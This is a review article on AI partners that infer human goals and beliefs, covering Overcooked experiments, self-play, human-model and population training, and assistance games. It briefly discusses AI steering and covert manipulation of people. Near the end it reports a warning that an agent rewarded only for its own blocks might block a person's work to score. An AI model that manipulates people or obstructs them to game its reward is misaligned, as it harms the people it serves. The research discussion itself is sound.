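# AI partners that reason about human goals and beliefs: joint performance, its measurement, and the line between adapting and steering

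## Joint tasks in which neither partner knows the other's intentions

Human-AI collaboration is the study and design of AI systems that work with people on shared tasks. The AI system, called an AI partner, takes its own actions in the same kitchen, workshop or computer game as the person, and the two receive a joint score. Each has to act before knowing the other's intention, meaning the goal or subtask the other is currently trying to complete. Researchers have mostly approached this problem by giving the AI partner a model of the person, which can cover the person's goals, beliefs and future actions.

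*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba et al., 2024) gives a small example in which a person and an AI agent have to put out a fire. They need both a fire extinguisher and a hydrant, and each of them must fetch one. They cannot talk, but each can see the other move. The person stands closer to the hydrant. If the AI assumes that the person will take the nearest tool regardless of what the AI does, its best plan is to make the long walk to the extinguisher. If the person infers the AI's goal from its movements, the AI can save time by heading for the hydrant, because the person will see this and go for the extinguisher instead.

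Yu and colleagues give no distances for the example, but invented ones show how the choice depends on the probability q that the person switches tools. Suppose the long walk always takes 10 steps, a successful swap takes 6, and a failed swap, in which the person takes the hydrant anyway and the AI has to turn back, takes 12. Heading for the hydrant then takes 6q + 12(1 − q) = 12 − 6q steps on average, which is fewer than 10 when q is above one third.

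That q depends on three unknowns. The first is what the person wants. Both players want the fire out, but the person may also want to avoid carrying a heavy extinguisher, and the AI cannot see that. The second is what the person thinks the AI is doing, since two steps toward the hydrant might look like a detour around a wall. The third is how the person reacts, since someone who has read the AI correctly may still keep heading for the hydrant and expect the AI to give way. Suppose the person reads the movement correctly 60% of the time, switches in half of those cases, and never switches otherwise. Then q is 0.3 and the AI should take the long walk. If a clearer first move raises the 60% to 80%, q rises to 0.4 and the hydrant becomes the better choice, even though the person's wishes and habits have not changed.

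Few systems deal with this kind of uncertainty. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*. Only ten modelled uncertainty about the human, and in seven the person and AI adapted to each other. They chose works to cover the range of mechanisms, not the whole literature, so these proportions are a rough guide.

### The task in symbols

Researchers usually model a joint task as a two-player cooperative Markov game, also known as a multi-agent Markov decision process. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where both players stand and who holds which tool. At each time step, both players choose an *action* simultaneously, and the two actions and the current state determine the next state, possibly with some randomness. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The *shared reward* is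 a number that both players receive at each step, and the *expected return* is the total reward over an episode, averaged over the randomness in the world and in the two policies.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, build the game from six parts: the possible states $S$, the actions $A$ open to each player, a rule $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, the shared reward $R$, a distribution $\rho_0$ over starting states, and the number $H$ of the last time step. With $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ for the AI's policy and $\pi_{\text{person}}$ for the person's, the expected return is

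$$J(\pi_{\text{AI}}, \pi_{\text{person}}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s_t, a_t^{\text{AI}}, a_t^{\text{person}})\right].$$

Some authors let the game run forever and multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1, so that early rewards count for more.

$J$ has two arguments, so the value of an AI policy depends on who the partner is. The policy that maximises $J$ for a particular partner is the *best response* to that partner. For example, the long walk is a best response to a person who always grabs the nearest tool, and the hydrant is a best response to one who watches and yields. The AI doesn't know the true $\pi_{\text{person}}$, so it must substitute a *human model* that predicts what the person will do.

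Yu and colleagues use a version in which players earn reward only by reaching one of several goal states, which ends the game. Each player sees the other's past actions but not the other's goal. An agent's intention can therefore be defined as the goal state it is heading for. A player who wants to infer the other's goal must look at more than the current state, because the AI's current position does not show where it came from.

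The definition doesn't settle how finely to divide the task. Van-Horenbeke and Peer (2021), in *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, give the example of going to the bakery, which is an action for someone whose goal is to get bread and a goal for someone deciding whether to leave the house. They also report that several authors avoid the word "intention" because its definition varies so much between fields, some of which include the whole plan in it.

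### Inferring a goal from actions

An observer who watches someone move can estimate that person's goal with Bayes' rule. Write $P(g)$ for the probability the observer gives to goal $g$ before seeing anything, and $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ for the probability that someone pursuing $g$ would take action $a$ in state $s$. After $t$ observed steps,

$$P(g \mid s_{1:t}, a_{1:t}) = \frac{P(g)\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi(a_i \mid s_i, g)}{\sum_{g'} P(g')\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi(a_i \mid s_i, g')}.$$

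In the fire example, suppose the observer starts at 50% for each tool, and a step toward the hydrant has probability 0.8 for someone who is going there and 0.3 for someone who wants the extinguisher. One step raises the probability of the hydrant to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.15), or about 73%, and a second raises it to about 88%. Steps that are equally likely under both goals don't change the probabilities, however many the observer sees.

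All the psychology is in $\pi(a \mid s, g)$. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, obtain it by running a planner backwards. They assume that people plan roughly rationally, with the probability of an action rising with its expected value:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_g(s, a)\big)$$

$Q_g(s,a)$ is the expected value of taking action $a$ and then continuing toward $g$ (in Baker and colleagues' mazes, the negative of the expected cost of the walk), and $\beta$ sets how consistently the person picks the better option. When $\beta$ is high, one step off the shortest path to the hydrant nearly rules it out as the goal, but when $\beta$ is low, the observer expects people to wander and learns little from any single step. In three experiments, participants watched animated figures move through simple mazes, and models of this type closely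 predicted their judgments about the figures' goals.

A partner's inferences also depend on which goals it considers possible. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. An observer who assumes she has one fixed destination has to treat her first steps as noise, but one who allows for a change of goal, or for an errand on the way such as posting a letter, can explain the whole path. An AI partner that assumes one fixed goal per episode will likewise treat some of a person's actions as noise when that person changes plans halfway.

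The same rule also works with the person as the observer. Yu and colleagues use it to model what the person concludes about the AI, and adding this model raised joint scores in their experiments with human participants. Here $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ stands for how the person *expects* the AI to act, which can be quite different from how it does act. The AI's estimate of the person's belief is called a *second-order belief*.

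### Overcooked, the common test bed

Most experiments on these questions use a cooking game, a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked that Carroll, Shah and colleagues built in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Zhang and colleagues count over 700 papers that have since used Overcooked to study coordination with partners an agent did not train with.

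Two chefs share a kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions into a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery gives both players a reward of 20, and they try to deliver as many soups as they can before time runs out. The main comparisons by Carroll and colleagues used a limit of 400 steps. A player has six actions: the four directions, waiting, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the player is facing. Onions and dishes come from dispensers that never run out.

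The fire problem occurs often in this kitchen. Carroll and colleagues describe a moment when one soup is finished and one pot still lacks an onion. Given the layout, the person should fetch the onion and the AI should serve the soup. But the person is close to the dish dispenser and appears to be going for a dish. An AI that assumes the person plays optimally will expect them to turn around, so it will keep going for a dish itself. Both players end up doing the same job while the pot stays unfilled.

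The five original layouts differ in how much the players need each other.

| Layout | What the kitchen is like | Can one player make and serve soup alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small space where players easily collide | Yes |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate areas, each player better placed for a different job | Yes |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop in which players can block each other | Yes |
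| Forced Coordination | Two separate areas, neither with everything a soup needs | No |
| Counter Circuit | A loop around a counter, with a shortcut if players pass onions across it | Yes |

*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *required* cooperation, where the team cannot reach the goal unless everyone takes part, as in Forced Coordination, from *non-required* cooperation, where one player could do the whole job, as in Counter Circuit. In Counter Circuit a person can cook and deliver while the AI stands idle, and the score does not record who did the work.

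Overcooked covers only part of the problem. Both players know from the start that soup earns points, so the person's intention is uncertain only for subtasks, such as whether to fetch an onion or a dish and which pot to use. Both players also see the whole kitchen. A successor, *OvercookedV2* (2025), keeps the five layouts and adds several recipes, with an indicator showing which one to cook. When only one player can see the indicator, the other has to wait and learn the recipe by watching. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) lists communication as another addition, through either signals with no fixed meaning or a button that reveals the recipe and so needs no prior agreement.

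### Where the subject comes from

The oldest strand of computing research on this problem is plan recognition, which means working out someone's goal, and the remaining steps toward it, from their actions so far. Van-Horenbeke and Peer describe a "keyhole" version, in which the observer only watches and the actor behaves as if nobody were there. An AI partner is rarely in that position, because its own actions change the behaviour it is trying to explain. Van-Horenbeke and Peer also distinguish actors who try to deceive the observer from actors who help by giving cues, and a good human teammate will often give such cues.

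The idea of *theory of mind* comes from psychology. Premack and Woodruff (1978), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, said that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a theory because mental states cannot be observed directly and because attributing them helps to predict behaviour. They showed an adult chimpanzee videotapes of a man facing problems, such as being locked in a cage, and then photographs that included the solution, such as a key. The chimpanzee consistently chose the right photograph. They explained this by supposing that it understood what the man was trying to do, but a chimpanzee that had only learned to match keys to locks would also choose the key. Similarly, when an AI partner responds well to people, its responses alone do not show that it represents anyone's goals.

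In work on AI partners, reasoning about a person's goals or beliefs means only that the program estimates them and updates its estimates as it watches the person. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) adds the second-order case, in which an AI learner models what its human teacher thinks it has learned so far. If the person is wrong about what the AI knows, the interaction can go badly even when the person's goal is clear.

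The practice of planning around imperfect people came from research on human-robot interaction. Carroll and colleagues credit that field with already accepting that a robot should not treat its human partner as optimal, and they present their own study as a test of this point in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks learn by trial and error from reward. The other main source of ideas is the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines as a game with one shared reward whose parameters only the human can observe. In an assistance game, unlike in Overcooked, the AI starts out unsure of what earns points.

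### Adaptation, influence and steering

*Adaptation* means that the AI changes its own actions to fit what the person wants, does or believes. *Influence* is any change the AI causes in the person's actions, beliefs or preferences, measured against a stated baseline. The baseline is there because of a question that Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put to any claim that an AI has influenced someone: relative to what? Their own answer is an AI that does nothing. If $\xi^\theta$ is the course that a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions take over time, a policy $\pi$ has influence when

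$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

with $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ the policy of never acting. The definition used for joint tasks is a little wider, as it counts changed actions too.

Suppose the person at the fire would walk to the hydrant if the AI stood still. An AI that takes the long walk doesn't change that choice, but one that heads for the hydrant does. Inaction is an awkward baseline for teammates, though, because a person who sees the AI standing motionless may hesitate, or decide that it has broken down and try to fetch both tools. Compared with that behaviour, even the long walk influences what the person does.

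*Steering* is influence that the AI's planning or training selects for because the change in the person raises the score. One way to check for it is to hold the person's behaviour fixed and see whether the plan still scores best. With the invented distances, if the person always takes the hydrant, the hydrant plan takes 12 steps and the long walk takes 10. The hydrant plan is better only if the person switches, so it counts as steering. It also looks like adaptation, since the AI chose it to suit a person who pays attention. One example cannot settle whether steering and adaptation are distinct in general.

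Carroll and colleagues define a related notion, an *incentive* for influence, which exists when every optimal policy changes the course of the person's mental state. It is broader than steering in one respect, because it includes changes that do not affect the score. For example, a person who watches the AI fetch the extinguisher learns how fast it walks. Every optimal plan might have this effect, even though the score would be the same without it.

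None of these words implies harm. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason to have an AI tutor or a therapy chatbot. Manipulation is a narrower term, which *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reserves for an AI that covertly steers a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. In the fire example, the objective is shared and the AI acts openly.

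## Training an AI partner on models of how people act

Reinforcement learning often takes millions of practice games, far more than people can play, so researchers need a substitute for the person during training. The easiest one to use is a copy of the agent itself. This method, called *self-play*, has produced programs that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft, but its agents often make poor partners for people.

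### Conventions that only copies share

In Coordination Ring, the kitchen with a narrow loop, players who walk in opposite directions block each other. In a simplified version, each player picks a direction once, and the team delivers a soup, worth 20 points, only if the directions match.

| | Partner goes clockwise | Partner goes counterclockwise |
|---|---|---|
| **AI goes clockwise** | 20 | 0 |
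| **AI goes counterclockwise** | 0 | 20 |

Suppose that early in training the agent goes clockwise 55% of the time. Its copy does the same, so clockwise earns 11 points on average and counterclockwise earns 9. Training therefore makes clockwise more likely, which widens the gap, until the agent always goes clockwise and scores 20 with its copy. A second training run with a different random seed may produce an agent that always goes counterclockwise. Agents from these two runs would score 0 together. Researchers call a game between separately trained agents *cross-play*, and a cross-play score far below the self-play score suggests that each agent has settled on a private convention. A person who picks each direction half the time would average 10 points with either agent.

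The agent could do better by watching its partner's first step and following. Self-play gives it no reason to learn this, because the copy it trains with always goes the same way. In a cooperative game, neither copy gains by departing from a convention that works. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with competitive games, where each copy gains by finding new ways to beat the other and so keeps producing new situations to learn from.

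A partner's mistakes are also more harmful than an opponent's. Carroll and colleagues compare two tiny games. In the competitive game, an agent that assumes perfect play expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the shared-reward game, it expects 8 points and gets 1 when the partner makes a mistake. Conventions can also be much stranger than a walking direction. Agents that trained together on the cooperative card game Hanabi learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

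### Cloning people from recorded games

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues tested whether even a crude model of people would be a better training partner than a copy of the agent itself. They recorded pairs of people playing in the five Overcooked kitchens, kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen, and divided the recordings into two sets. On one set they trained a human model by *behaviour cloning*, which treats imitation as a classification problem in which the model predicts which of six actions the person took, given the state of the kitchen. They trained a second clone, the "proxy human", on the other set to stand in for people in simulated tests. They then made the first clone the agent's partner and used reinforcement learning to find a best response to it.

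The self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves but poorly with the proxy human. The best response to the clone did much better with the proxy. The proxy's mistakes explain only part of the self-play agents' drop. An agent trained directly with the proxy, which therefore had a perfect model of its partner, scored far higher than they did.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and gave each one of three AI partners: a self-play agent, an agent from a group that had trained together, or the best response to the clone. Everyone played in all five kitchens. The best response scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. The clones predicted people badly in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, which may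 explain the weaker results there.

The agents also behaved differently. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually acted as if traffic would move in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other, whereas the agent trained as a best response to the clone used both.

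A clone acts more randomly than a fully trained agent, so training with one exposes the AI to more situations, and this might explain the results whether or not the clone resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because the agents from the group had failed too, but they proposed testing it by training a single agent through self-play on many different kitchens and checking whether it then works better with people.

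### Assuming that people play well

If the reward is known, the simplest way to model people without recordings is to assume that they play optimally. One agent in the 2019 study, a planner, worked out the best joint plan, took the first step, and planned again after the partner moved. Replanning corrects for mistakes the partner has already made, but each new plan still assumes perfect play from then on. The planner's score dropped sharply when it was paired with the proxy human, and much of the drop seemed to come from assuming a partner who moved faster.

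*Boltzmann rationality* is the usual name for the roughly rational model from goal inference, in which better actions are more likely. It can also give a probability to a whole course of action $\tau$, from the first step to the last:

$$p(\tau) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, G(\tau)\big),$$

where $G(\tau)$ is the total reward that $\tau$ earns, with later rewards counting for less. This approach needs very little data, because the reward function does most of the work.

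The model predicts poorly when people make the same mistake repeatedly. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter who takes route A four days in a row although route B is better. Suppose these are the only two routes and, to use invented numbers, B is better by 2 units of reward and $\beta$ is 1. The model gives A a probability of $1/(1+e^2)$, or about 12%. Four days of A in a row should then happen about once in 5,000 tries, yet the forecast for A on the fifth day is still 12%. The destination is already known and the model treats each day's choice as independent, so past trips don't change the forecast.

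Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign probabilities to whole policies:

$$p(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\beta J(\pi)\big),$$

with $J(\pi)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$. The person in effect picks a habit, and good habits are more likely than bad ones. Each observed action then shifts the probabilities toward habits that fit it, so after four days the model predicts route A. In Overcooked, this model predicted people's actions far better than Boltzmann rationality did. It was about as accurate as a behaviour-cloned model, although it had only watched each person for part of a game lasting under three minutes. Its test as a basis for joint play used a simulated human, however, and it still requires a known reward and people who play reasonably well.

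### How a clone's errors build up

Behaviour cloning requires neither of those things, but it does require recordings that cover the situations the clone will meet, and the clone's own errors can lead it into situations they don't cover. Suppose a clone errs on average once in 1,000 steps and never gets back on track. It spends an average of about 19 steps off course in a game of 200 steps and about 70 in a game of 400, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the time off course. If the clone recovered immediately from every error, it would average only 0.4 steps off course in the longer game.

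*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no imitation method can avoid this growth with the square of the game's length in the worst case, even if it can ask the expert for advice during training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that many experiments have found compounding errors, and mentions one remedy, which is to add noise while recording the expert so that the recordings show how to recover from mistakes.

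Carroll and colleagues' clones kept walking into each other, so the team added a rule that made a clone act randomly after it had been stuck in one place for three steps. An AI that trains with a clone can also come to rely on quirks that no real person has.

A clone may also miss much of the variety in human play. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, compared the clones' games with those of real players and found that the clones covered only a narrow part of the range of human play. This also weakens simulated tests, most of which use a clone as the proxy human.

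### Populations of artificial partners

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) uses no human recordings. Its method, Fictitious Co-Play, starts with 32 self-play agents that train separately from different random seeds. It saves a copy of each agent at the start of training, when the agent earns half its final reward, and at the end. Agents from different seeds learn different conventions, and the earlier copies stand in for beginners. The method then freezes all 96 copies and trains one more agent to play well with the whole pool.

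In the payoff table, if the pool of partners is split evenly between the two directions, any fixed choice earns 10 points on average, so the new agent does better by watching its partner first. Training the partners separately keeps their conventions different, whereas agents that train together tend to converge on the same one. Because the partners are frozen, they can't learn to accommodate the new agent, so it has to adapt to them.

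Training without the early versions cut deliveries per game from 10.6 to 4.7 with a proxy human and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a partner that moved at random. Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a mix of agents. Fictitious Co-Play delivered more soups than self-play, a jointly trained population or an agent trained to play with a clone of human players, and participants preferred it to all three. But that clone had learned from only half of the five games recorded per kitchen, so the study doesn't show that human data are useless.

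Different seeds can still produce near-duplicates. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, therefore give the partners a bonus for variety. They average the policies of the $n$ partners into $\bar\pi$ and reward the entropy of that average,

$$\mathcal{H}(\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid s)\log\bar\pi(a \mid s).$$

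If two partners both always go clockwise, the entropy is 0. If one always goes clockwise and the other always goes counterclockwise, it is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Two partners that each choose a direction by coin toss also get 0.69, so the bonus can reward randomness as well as distinct conventions. Zhang and colleagues later measured how much the members of such populations differ. In Forced Coordination, the two most similar partners in a maximum-entropy population differed by 0.005 on their scale, compared with 0.112 for Fictitious Co-Play.

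Zhao and colleagues' method also trains the final agent more with the partners it does worst with. In an online test, the agent scored higher on average than Fictitious Co-Play and about as well as pairs of people.

All of these partners try to earn points for soup, but a person may have other preferences. Yu, Gao and colleagues built a kitchen in which onion soup is the quickest way to score but tomato soup also counts. Every partner in their Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to cook onions. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent trained with this pool added onions and ruined it.

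Their own method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives many of the training partners a hidden reward, which is a randomly weighted sum of events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. They prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it a sensible choice, although in practice the method covers only the events that its designers list. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, their agent scored 278 points and the best competing agent scored 23. They also tested it with 60 volunteers in five kitchens. In the tomato kitchen, it was the only agent that ever correctly added a tomato to a pot that already held some. In the easier onion kitchens, it scored about the same as the others.

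Laidlaw and Dragan point out that a population with too little variety leaves out real people, while one with too much makes cooperation impossible. If the partner in the ring picks a new direction at random on every step, for example, watching the last step doesn't help predict the next one. A population also doesn't provide an explicit prediction of what a particular person will do next.

### Results with people in 2025 and 2026

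Jha and colleagues ran a test very close to the one Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They trained an agent by ordinary self-play but changed the kitchen every game, using a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ layouts. Eighty people played with the agent in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, neither of which it had seen. It scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained in those kitchens. In simulated tests on 100 new kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play agents scored zero.

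So the failures of 2019 came at least partly from training in a single kitchen, an explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely. An agent that sees only one layout can memorise a sequence of moves, but an agent that sees a new layout every game has to learn habits that work in many kitchens, such as staying out of the other player's way. The many-kitchen agent did collide with people less often than the other agents.

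The highest score went to E3T, a self-play method that adds randomness to the partner's actions and trains a network to predict them. Participants still gave the many-kitchen agent better ratings, especially for adapting to them, and they rated a version of it with extra practice in the test kitchen significantly higher than E3T. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent loses points when it goes along with a person's poor plan.

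Training in varied kitchens doesn't remove private conventions, though. Zhang and colleagues trained several agents in this way and found that some set off clockwise with an onion from one corner of Coordination Ring while others went counterclockwise, as in the payoff table. They also tried a simpler game, in which two players score only if they both go to the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play across many layouts could handle new goal positions but did much worse with new partners.

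Cross-Environment Co-Play varies both the partners and the kitchens during training. It first trains six agents across many kitchens and saves early, middle and late versions of each. The final agent then trains with these frozen versions, again across many kitchens, and also has to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move. In a study, 73 people each played one game with each of six kinds of agent. The Cross-Environment Co-Play agent scored significantly higher than the other five, which included Fictitious Co-Play, maximum-entropy training and the method of Jha and colleagues. This is the strongest recent result with human partners, but the study did not include E3T, so it is unclear which of the two would score higher.

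The agent appears to detect how skilled its partner is. In one Coordination Ring situation, one pot holds two onions and a nearer pot holds one. With a well-trained partner, the agent drops its onion in the nearer pot and leaves the partner to finish the job. With a beginner, it tends to go to the fuller pot, so at least one soup starts cooking. Its internal estimate of skill loosely matched how much Overcooked experience the human participants reported. Zhang and colleagues found that the agent tracks broad skill better than a particular partner's intentions.

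*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also supports training with varied partners. It reports that the benefits of practice with a range of suboptimal partners carried over to play with 40 people, although teams that included a person generally scored lower than pairs of AI agents. Researchers have also started to test more complicated settings. Participants in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) made burritos while seeing only part of the kitchen, and *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) included teams of two people and one AI.

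Partners built on language models can reason about a person in words without first playing thousands of games. *DPMT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) combines a small, fast model that chooses the next subtask with a slower one that infers what the person knows, how they like to work and what they intend. In a kitchen with a narrow passage, the system averaged 101 points, compared with 60 for an earlier language-model agent and 23 for the same system without the inference step. However, the human player followed a fixed strategy, which made the experiment closer to a test with a scripted partner than to ordinary play, and there were only five games per condition.

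In *TOM2VEC*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict a compressed version of its partner's reasoning before choosing its own action. This raised its average Overcooked score from 94.7 to 106.7. Although it trained only with copies of itself, it scored 17.3 points higher than the untrained model when its partner was GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. These partners were all AI systems, so the evidence for language models as partners for people is still weaker than the evidence for training with varied partners and kitchens.

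### People who change their play

Nearly all of these methods treat the person as fixed. A frozen partner can react to the AI, for example by walking around it, but never learns what to expect from the AI. Laidlaw and Dragan's model learns about the person during a game but assumes that the person's policy stays the same. The proof behind Hidden-Utility Self-Play likewise covers only people who don't adapt.

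Real players do adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents kept to one route for delivering soup even when a person was in the way, and people learned to keep clear of it. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is why the self-play agents' disadvantage was smaller with real people than with the proxy human. The payoff table shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the AI goes counterclockwise in all ten rounds with either partner. The team scores 0 with a clone that always goes clockwise, but 160 with a person who starts clockwise and switches after two failed rounds.

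People may also change their role without any effect on the score. In an Overcooked study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people who played with an AI tended to deliver dishes themselves and leave the onions to the AI, and the team's performance stayed about the same. A clone trained on games between two people would have no examples of how people divide the work with that AI.

Carroll and colleagues suggested periodically recording people playing with the current AI and retraining the human model on the new games. But people can then adapt to the retrained AI, which makes the recordings out of date again. The belief model of Yu, Kasumba and colleagues does not treat people's behavior as fixed, because the person it predicts responds to what the AI seems to be doing.

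## Helping a person whose goal is unknown

In Overcooked, the AI partner only has to work out which job the person will do next. But when someone wants help with a house, a meal or a computer program, the AI often doesn't know what the result should look like. Researchers model this situation as an assistance game.

### A game with a hidden goal

An assistance game adds a set $\Theta$ of possible *reward parameters* to the two-player game described earlier. Each value $\theta$ in $\Theta$ encodes one thing the person might want, such as a blueprint or a list of tests that a program should pass. The game begins by drawing a starting state and a $\theta$ from a known distribution $p(s_1, \theta)$, and only the person sees $\theta$. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the shared reward as $R(s, a^{\text{person}}, a^{\text{AI}}; \theta)$ to show that it depends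 on the goal. If $J_\theta$ is the expected return when the goal is $\theta$, with early rewards counting for more, then averaging over the possible goals gives

$$J(\pi_{\text{person}}, \pi_{\text{AI}}) = \sum_{\theta \in \Theta} p(\theta)\, J_\theta(\pi_{\text{person}}, \pi_{\text{AI}}),$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the probability of drawing $\theta$. The person's policy $\pi_{\text{person}}(a \mid s, \theta)$ can depend on the goal. The AI's policy $\pi_{\text{AI}}(a \mid h_t)$ can depend only on the history $h_t$, meaning the states and actions so far.

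Suppose the person's policy is fixed and the AI has a model of it. Each human action then has a known probability given the state and $\theta$, so the AI can treat the person as part of the environment. This makes the AI a single agent in a world whose full state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, of which it sees only $s$. Such a problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The best policy in a POMDP depends on the past only through the agent's *belief*, which here means the current state and the probability of each $\theta$. The AI updates those probabilities with Bayes' rule whenever the person acts. Solving the POMDP gives the best response to the person's policy.

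Fixing the person's policy ignores that the person may choose actions in order to teach. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore treats the person as a second decision-maker, and illustrates the difference with an office-supply game. The person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$, and only the person knows $\theta$.

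If $\theta$ is 0.49, a person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02 points, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that starts with no idea of $\theta$ will take two staples as a sign of a clear preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own output is then worth 0.02 points less, but the team's total rises by about 4. No one has to program in the teaching or the learning, since both follow from the shared reward.

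Finding the best pair of policies also reduces to a POMDP. The reduction uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see and gives the person a rule with one action for each possible $\theta$. The hidden state is no larger than before, but the coordinator has to choose from a potentially huge number of rules. The result also assumes that the two players can agree on their policies in advance, which a person and an unfamiliar AI usually can't.

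### When to help and when to wait

In the fire example, two steps toward the hydrant raised the probability that it was the goal from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. The same numbers can illustrate how an AI should act on such a belief. Suppose the person has goal A or goal B, each with probability 0.5 at the start, and takes an action that has probability 0.8 under A and 0.3 under B. Helping with A earns 4 points if A is the goal and loses 8 if it isn't. Neutral work, such as tidying up, earns 1 point either way.

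If $p$ is the probability of A, helping earns on average

$$4p - 8(1 - p) = 12p - 8,$$

which is more than 1 only when $p$ is above 0.75. At the start, helping would lose 2 points on average. After one action $p$ is 0.73 and helping would earn 0.73, so the AI should stay with neutral work. After a second such action $p$ is 0.88, helping earns about 2.5, and the AI should help.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the penalty for a mistake were 2 points instead of 8, helping would be better whenever $p$ exceeded 0.5, and the AI should start after the first action. Two AI partners with the same belief can therefore be right to act differently if their payoffs differ.

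The AI can also calculate the value of watching the person. When $p$ is 0.73, there is a 66% chance that the person will repeat the action, after which helping earns 2.5. Otherwise $p$ falls to 0.43 and neutral work earns 1. The AI therefore expects about 2 points from its next decision if it watches first, compared with 1 if it decides without watching. A full solution of the POMDP accounts for this value, so it may choose a less productive action now because that action lets the person reveal more.

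These calculations depend on the AI's model of how people act. Suppose that people with goal B take the observed action half the time instead of 30% of the time. Two observations then justify a probability of only 0.72. An AI that still assumed 30% would calculate 0.88 and help, earning 0.63 points on average when neutral work would have earned 1.

### A Minecraft house with a hidden blueprint

A few lines of arithmetic are enough when there are only two possible goals. Earlier studies of assistance games had fewer than 20, and many researchers thought the approach would not scale. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, inside a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, each of which holds either air or one of nine kinds of block. Only the person sees the blueprint, which appears as a transparent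 overlay. The person and the AI can't talk, but each sees what the other does. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and a mistake loses 1.

The blueprints come from houses that Minecraft players designed, so they have regularities an AI can learn, and the test houses differ from the training houses. Some help requires little information about the goal. Once the person has outlined the foundation, for example, the AI can dig it out without knowing anything about the roof, but decorations are much harder to guess.

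Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint. When the blueprint was hidden and its partner was a model trained to imitate human players, it built 0% of the house on average.

Early in training, the agent can't infer the person's goal, so most of the blocks it places are wrong. The AI in the worked example has the same problem when it helps at $p = 0.5$ and loses 2 points on average. The reward is also noisy, because it includes the points from the person's actions and accumulates over up to 1,500 steps. The clearest pattern in the data is that building loses points, so the agent stops building. It then gets little practice at building, which it would need to do once it could predict the house.

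The agent's share of the house rose to 7% when it was rewarded only for its own blocks and given an extra training signal for choosing the right kind of block. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this change could be dangerous, because the agent no longer shares the person's reward. It might gain by keeping the person from placing blocks and placing them itself.

#### Separating prediction from action

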